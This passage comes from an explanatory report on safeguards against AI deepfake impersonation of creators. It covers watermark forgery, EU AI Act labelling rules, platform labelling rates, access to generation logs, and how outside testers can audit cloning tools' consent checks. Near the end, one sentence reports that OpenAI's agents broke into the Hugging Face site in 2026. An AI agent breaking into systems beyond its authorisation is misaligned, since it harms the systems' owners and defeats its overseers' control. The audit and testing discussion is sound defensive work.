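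Watermarks can also be forged. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of one family of image watermarks in which an attacker needed only one marked picture to remove or imitate the mark. Someone who wanted to discredit a reporter could, in principle, add an "AI-generated" mark to a genuine picture of her.

Even a genuine watermark doesn't show whether the person depicted consented. If a creator licenses her avatar to a skincare brand and a scammer copies her with the same service, both videos carry the same watermark. A signed record might add that software replaced the voice, but the entry would be the same with or without her permission. The company could add a statement that the person shown has agreed, but the signature would prove only that the company made the statement, which would be only as reliable as its consent check. Posting a video without protective noise isn't evidence of consent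 either.

### The EU's labelling rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers of AI generators to ensure that synthetic images, video, sound and text carry machine-readable marks. It also requires professional users to disclose deepfakes clearly, no later than when viewers first see them. This disclosure duty is lighter for satire and fiction.

The European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add marks. That grace period is now over, and the labelling duty for users was not delayed. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), notes that the amendment's only other change to these duties was to the procedure for approving codes of practice. Deepfakes published before 2 August need no mark or label, according to the European Commission's *Signing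 the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to comply:

- A company outside the EU has to label a deepfake that it posts on the open internet, since it can foresee that Europeans will see it.
- A business that merely commissions an advertisement, and doesn't control how the agency uses AI, has no labelling duty. If Skaind's account of its fake Arielle Lorre advertisement is right, the duty would have fallen on its agency.
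- Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons is exempt, which leaves out many harassers.
- Platforms that only distribute other people's content are exempt too. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks, but the Act doesn't oblige them to.

The marking duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing or that leave the meaning of the material substantially unchanged. A lip-sync edit that makes a creator appear to say new words should not qualify for this exemption. The duty directly binds makers of finished products but not makers of bare models, so someone who imitates a creator with an open-weight model set up at home may not be using any product whose maker had to add a mark.

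Companies can show that they comply with the marking rule by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and a board of national representatives judged adequate in July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The code generally asks for several layers of marking, because no single method always survives. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum fine for breaking the rule at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A copied creator can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives her no compensation.

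The amendment goes much further for sexual deepfakes than for fake endorsements, which generator makers only have to mark. Since 2 December it has banned the sale of generators that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the maker has reasonable safeguards. Tools intended to make intimate images of real people should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The same approach could cover endorsements, although it is much easier to tell whether a picture shows nudity than whether a smiling woman with a vial agreed to appear in it.

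Critics say the marking rule burdens the wrong people. Masnick (2026) argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that a mark reduces every use of AI to a yes or no, and gives people who dislike AI a way to accuse careful users. Masnick was writing about text, after Anthropic began watermarking Claude's output, including text Claude had only edited, but the worry also applies to video. A reporter who used AI to translate her own interview could get the same "AI" label as a scammer who fabricated one. A label that distinguished "translated" from "words changed" would address much of this problem, and a signed record can include that detail.

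Masnick also thinks deepfakes have turned out to be a minor problem because people usually call them out. This argument is less convincing for mid-profile creators, since few commenters questioned the Stolen Faces videos. The more serious objection to marks and labels is that the people most likely to use them aren't trying to deceive anybody.

### What platforms show viewers

A mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it and displays the result. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its signed record intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. That month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The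 platforms labelled about 30 per cent of them.

Those tests are more than a year old and came before the EU's rules, so the platforms may have improved. More recently, TikTok labelled 4 per cent of the stolen-footage videos in the Stolen Faces network, but that figure measures something else. If the operators used a tool that added no mark, TikTok had no mark to read and had to detect the fakes itself.

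Detection software, which looks for traces that generators tend to leave, is a weak basis for automatic labels. Jia and colleagues work through an example in which 1 per cent of uploads are synthetic, and the software catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. Of 10,000 uploads, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 99, so more than half the labels would be on real videos. Some of those videos would belong to journalists, whose living depends on being believed. Copying a file through a screen or camera makes detection even harder. In one comparison, a detector that was right about 79 per cent of the time overall recognised only 0.1 per cent of fakes copied this way.

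### Account records and generation logs

The company behind a hosted generator often has better evidence than the video file contains. Its account records may include the customer's email address, payment details and IP addresses. Its generation log may contain the request, the uploaded picture and the finished video, which together would rule out a coincidental resemblance.

A copied person has to know which generator the copier used before she can ask for such a log. A watermark may be most useful to her for identifying that generator. Google's Gemini app, for instance, has let people check an image for the company's own watermark since November 2025. A positive result would tell her which company to approach, even if the platform never showed viewers a label.

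The company is unlikely to give a customer's records to a stranger who asks. In the United States she would normally have to file a lawsuit, against an unnamed defendant if necessary, and get a subpoena. Courts can order AI companies to produce such records, as a judge did in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, which had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. But a newspaper suing OpenAI itself has much more leverage than a blogger seeking one customer's uploads, and the company holding those uploads could argue that federal privacy law protects the contents of its users' requests.

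Copyright law already has a quick subpoena like the one the NO FAKES bill proposes. If somebody posts an altered copy of a video a creator owns, she can use the subpoena to make the platform identify the account holder. The subpoena probably doesn't reach an AI generator that never hosted the copy, so it may reveal who uploaded the video but not how they made it.

EU data protection law lets a person ask a company for the data it holds about her, including any available information about where the data came from. That should cover a photograph of her that a customer uploaded, but the company would have to find it among millions, which might require a face search. The company can also withhold details if disclosing them would infringe the customer's rights, so she may learn that somebody uploaded her picture without learning who. Police can usually get more through a warrant or court order,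 but they may not be interested in a single fake endorsement.

Delay can make all these routes fail. A company that deletes uploads within days, as PatientDesk AI does with voice recordings, may have none left by the time a creator finds the copy. The creator should write to the company as soon as she identifies it and ask it to keep the records, although it may have no duty to do so if she is not suing it.

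Even a complete log identifies an account, but not necessarily the person who used it. Customers share accounts, thieves steal them, and the person who made a video may not be the one who posted it. Keeping logs also exposes people who have done nothing wrong, such as a satirist or somebody using a voice tool to talk about an illness. Jia and colleagues recommend keeping identifying information only for as long as its purpose justifies. A year would be reasonable for uploads of real people's faces and voices, since New Yorkers have a year to bring a publicity claim. A company could delete other records much sooner.

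## Testing a safeguard from outside

Most creators know a generator's safeguard only as a claim on the company's website. A claim such as "our tool blocks unauthorised copies" is too vague to check. For anyone to test it, the company would have to state whom the tool protects, which inputs it covers and which of its products it applies to. It would also have to state how often the tool allows a copy that the person never agreed to, and how often it refuses somebody who has a right to one.

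A claim that omits any of these can be true but of little use to a creator. A company with a list of celebrity names does block some unauthorised copies. PatientDesk AI could truthfully say that Alania-2 requires a live reading, although Saygili and colleagues require one only for professional clones. A tool that refused every request would never allow an unauthorised copy, but nobody could use it. For the same reason, the audit protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) requires auditors to report both an instrument's detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

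A testable claim might read: "Since 1 December 2026, fewer than 1 in 1,000 uploads of another adult's voice to our instant or professional product have produced a clone. The product has refused fewer than 2 in 100 speakers who completed the check themselves."

### Why celebrities make poor test subjects

Testing a tool with celebrities can make it look safer than it is for a lifestyle blogger, because its blocklist may protect only celebrities. Celebrities are convenient to test because anyone can see whether the result looks like them.

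A tester who types a regional reporter's name into an image generator and gets a stranger's face has learned nothing about the tool's safeguards, because the model may be unable to draw the reporter from a name alone. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight image models on the names of 1,269 public figures. The generated faces tended to look more like the real person the more often people looked that person up on Wikipedia, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53. The study also tested a similar-looking made-up name for each person. For the least famous tenth, its method could hardly tell the real-name images from the made-up-name images, probably because the models were generating an arbitrary face in both cases. The reporter's main risk comes from people uploading images of them.

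Comparisons between more and less famous subjects also don't show how well safeguards protect mid-profile creators. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran 1,809 text prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and logos through fourteen image models. On average, the models refused prompts about the better-known subjects 1.2 times as often as prompts about the less-known ones, but also produced recognisable images of them 1.7 times as often. Even the less-known subjects were fairly well known, since the researchers got their list by asking a language model for names. None of the prompts included a photograph.

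Copiers also target people who aren't celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude images on the message board 4chan, found that non-celebrities were the subjects of 60 per cent of the videos and 53 per cent of the images. The copies were spread over so many people that no single case attracted much attention.

### A test with volunteers

A better test would use people who have given researchers written permission to copy them, perhaps 100 celebrities, 100 mid-profile creators and 100 private people with little public footage. The groups should be similar in age, sex, skin tone and language, because software errors can vary with each. Kato found a fourfold gap between male and female voice actors with a model trained on English speech, but the gap vanished with a model trained on Japanese actors.

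Every volunteer would supply a photograph, a short video and a voice recording. A tester would then open an ordinary account and make the same requests for each volunteer, on every tier of the product, to measure how often the tool allows copies without evidence of consent. The tester might ask the tool to show the person holding an invented product, to show her saying something she never said, and to read a harmless script in her voice. The tester would follow the instructions for customers and accept any refusal. Afterwards the volunteers would make the same requests for themselves, completing whatever check the tool requires, to measure how often it refuses rightful owners.

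Someone also has to decide whether the result looks like the volunteer. Hoag and colleagues used software for the equivalent decision, and it had been right about 68 per cent of the time on a set of labelled images. Testers with volunteers have an easier job because they can compare each result with one known person and show it to people who know that person.

With 100 people in each group, the test can detect fairly large differences. Suppose the tool copied six mid-profile creators and no celebrities. If fame made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. With 30 celebrities instead of 100, all six copies would be of mid-profile creators about one time in five by chance. Recruiting enough celebrities is probably the hardest part of the design, though a performers' union might help.

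The results would not stay valid for long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. ByteDance changed its upload rules on the day Pan Tianhong posted his video about Seedance, and OpenAI relaxed Sora's within six months. Testers should therefore repeat the full test after every announced change and run a small sample each week to catch unannounced ones. A weekly run of 30 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one failure if the failure rate had risen to 10 per cent, but only 26 per cent if it had risen to 1 per cent.

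### How much a clean result proves

If a tool wrongly allows a copy with probability *p*, the chance that it allows none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no copies get through, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

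| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Copies that could still get through per million unauthorised requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A company could advertise 300 clean trials as a perfect record, but that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a million unauthorised requests a day would produce 10,000 copies. Most customers presumably have permission, but if only one in 100 of those million requests was unauthorised, the company could still be producing up to 100 unauthorised copies a day.

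The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 requests involving ten volunteers are not independent. If the software has trouble with a particular face, it may well fail on all 30 requests for that person. In the worst case, the test amounts to ten trials and the upper bound is 26 per cent. Recruiting more volunteers is therefore better than making more requests for each one. If a tool copied none of 100 volunteers, the same requests would probably work on fewer than 3 per cent of similar people.

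The refusal figures are just as uncertain. If a tool refused four of 100 rightful owners, its true refusal rate could be from about 1 to 10 per cent.

It takes far fewer trials to show that a safeguard is missing than to show that one works. Using one employee's voice, Consumer Reports showed that four products lacked safeguards, but it could not determine from that voice how often the safeguards in the other two would fail.

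### Determined impostors

These bounds apply to ordinary requests chosen at random, but impostors choose the requests most likely to work. Suppose a tool handles 99 kinds of request correctly and always fails on one other kind. Random trials would give a failure rate of 1 per cent, but an impostor who knew this weak spot would succeed every time. Impostors who fail give up or go elsewhere, while those who succeed come back and may tell others, so unauthorised requests tend to concentrate on the weak spot. Impostors can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one copy, unless the company limited the number of tries.

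The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that sets standards for signing in and proving identity. Its rules for testing face checks, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024), acknowledge that the usual false-accept rate covers impostors who simply present their own faces and doesn't measure how well a check resists a dedicated attack.

Jia and colleagues recommend judging software that detects synthetic images by its worst setting as well as its average:

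*R*(worst) = the largest *R*ₑ over all tested settings *e*

Here *R*ₑ is the error rate in one setting. For a generator, a setting could be one combination of volunteer group, type of upload and product tier. The failure rate might average 1 per cent across all settings but be 10 per cent for mid-profile creators' photographs on the cheapest tier, which is the rate those creators would care about.

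An impostor may find a setting where the safeguard performs worse than in any setting tested. Specialists who try to break the safeguard under controlled conditions can come closer to finding that setting. They should give the details to the company and publish only the rate at which the safeguard failed.

### Who can check which safeguard

| Who can check | What they can check | What they still can't establish |
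|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | Consent steps, refusals, visible labels | How the tool treats other customers, and what the company stores |
| An auditor with inside access | Generation logs, registers of people, deletion of uploads | Whether a valid-looking consent record is genuine |
| Nobody, once the model is released | Whether users keep the safeguards on an open-weight model | How many altered copies are in use |

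An ordinary account may be enough to find out whether a tool protects one group worse than another. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, their access to the model's internals and the number of queries they could make. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. The classifiers were small and artificial, so the result may not carry over to video generators.

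Inside access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. In another experiment, auditors had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and seeing the model's internal layers was decisive. A tester without that access can reduce the risk of being deceived by signing up like any other customer, so that the company doesn't know which account to treat well.

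An auditor who can see the logs can also measure how the company's actual customers behave, which volunteers can't do. She could draw 300 cloned voices at random and look for a consent record for each. If all 300 had one, the share without a record would probably be below 1 per cent. The sample could also include determined copiers. The researchers know exactly what the volunteers uploaded and when, so the auditor can look for those files in the logs too. If the company promises to delete recordings after seven days, as PatientDesk AI does, she can check on the eighth day whether they are gone.

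Outsiders can test the released version of an open-weight model but not the altered copies that people run at home. Hoag and colleagues ran three such models on their own computers, and none refused any prompts. All eleven hosted models refused some prompts, from about 1 per cent for Stability AI's model to about half for one of Amazon's.

### Standards for identity checks

A consent check that uses a live selfie works much like the identity check a bank might use when somebody opens an account online, and laboratories already test checks of this kind. Under the FIDO rules, volunteers take selfies, and the software compares them with photographs on identity documents. The laboratory has sole control of the software during the test, and the vendor can't keep the test images.

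| | FIDO Level 1 | FIDO Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of volunteers | 25 | 100 |
| Accepting the wrong person | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 3,000 |
| Refusing the right person | Below 7 in 100 | Below 5 or 7 in 100, depending on how the software reads the document |
| Accepting a spoof, such as a fake face | At most 7% for any one kind, and 4% overall | The same |

These limits come from the May 2024 text, which the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) has since replaced. The number of volunteers largely explains the limits on wrong acceptances. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, while 100 people form 4,950. The rules also require 80 per cent confidence instead of 95. At 95 per cent, 4,950 comparisons without a wrong acceptance would support a limit of only about 1 in 1,650.

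The FIDO Alliance (2024) certified a face check made by the British company iProov. At Level 1, the check accepted the wrong person 0.021 per cent of the time, refused the right person 0.14 per cent of the time and accepted no spoofs. The certificate names the laboratory and runs until January 2028, three and a half years after its issue. It covers comparisons of a selfie with a passport or driving licence. A cloning tool would have a different task, because it would have to compare the selfie with footage from, say, a creator's TikTok page. A buyer also could not tell from the certificate whether a cloning company applied the check to every tier of its product.

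The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, set duties for government services that verify identity, and these would also suit cloning companies well. Services must have independent bodies periodically test their face or voice matching, and must publish the results. They must also record each person's consent to the use of biometrics and publish how long they keep the data. No demographic group's error rate may be more than 25 per cent higher than the overall rate. A cloning company could apply the same limit to groups with different levels of fame. If its tool wrongly copied 1 per cent of all volunteers, it could wrongly copy no more than 1.25 per cent of the mid-profile creators among them. The Kantara Initiative, a certification body, has turned the guidelines into criteria that an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital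 identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Older spoofing tests concentrate on what a person presents to the camera. Laboratories can use a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, to test software against fake media that enters the system by another route. It also requires them to check that the software accepts legitimate users, so a vendor can't pass by rejecting everyone. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported that the test laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the specification in June 2026. An international standard is due in 2027.

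### Objections to outside tests

Cloning companies' terms forbid copying people without permission, and they may forbid security testing too. The volunteers' written permission deals with the first problem. When the tester ticks a box to say that the person has agreed, the statement is true, and the test shows whether the tool asked for any evidence. The company could still close the tester's account or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours to protect good-faith testers who follow established practices. The proposal covers the most advanced AI systems, but a voice-cloning company could add similar protection to its own terms.

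Publishing a tool's weaknesses may also help copiers. This matters little when the only safeguard is a ticked box, which any new customer can see. For a less obvious failure, the tester could tell the company privately, wait a fixed period such as 90 days, and then publish the failure rate without the requests that worked. Creators remain exposed during the wait, but without a deadline the company could put off the repair indefinitely.

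Companies that choose their own auditors are harder to deal with. *Who Audits Whom* grades an audit on who engaged the auditor, what systems the auditor relied on and what evidence there was, and the overall grade is the lowest of the three. A firm hired and paid by the company ranks below a regulator or an insurer, so excellent evidence can't make up for a dependent auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, public disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

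Even a well-known outside evaluator may have to accept restrictive terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. A volunteer test needs no such agreement because anyone can open an account, so an insurer, a journalists' union or a regulator could pay for one without asking the company.
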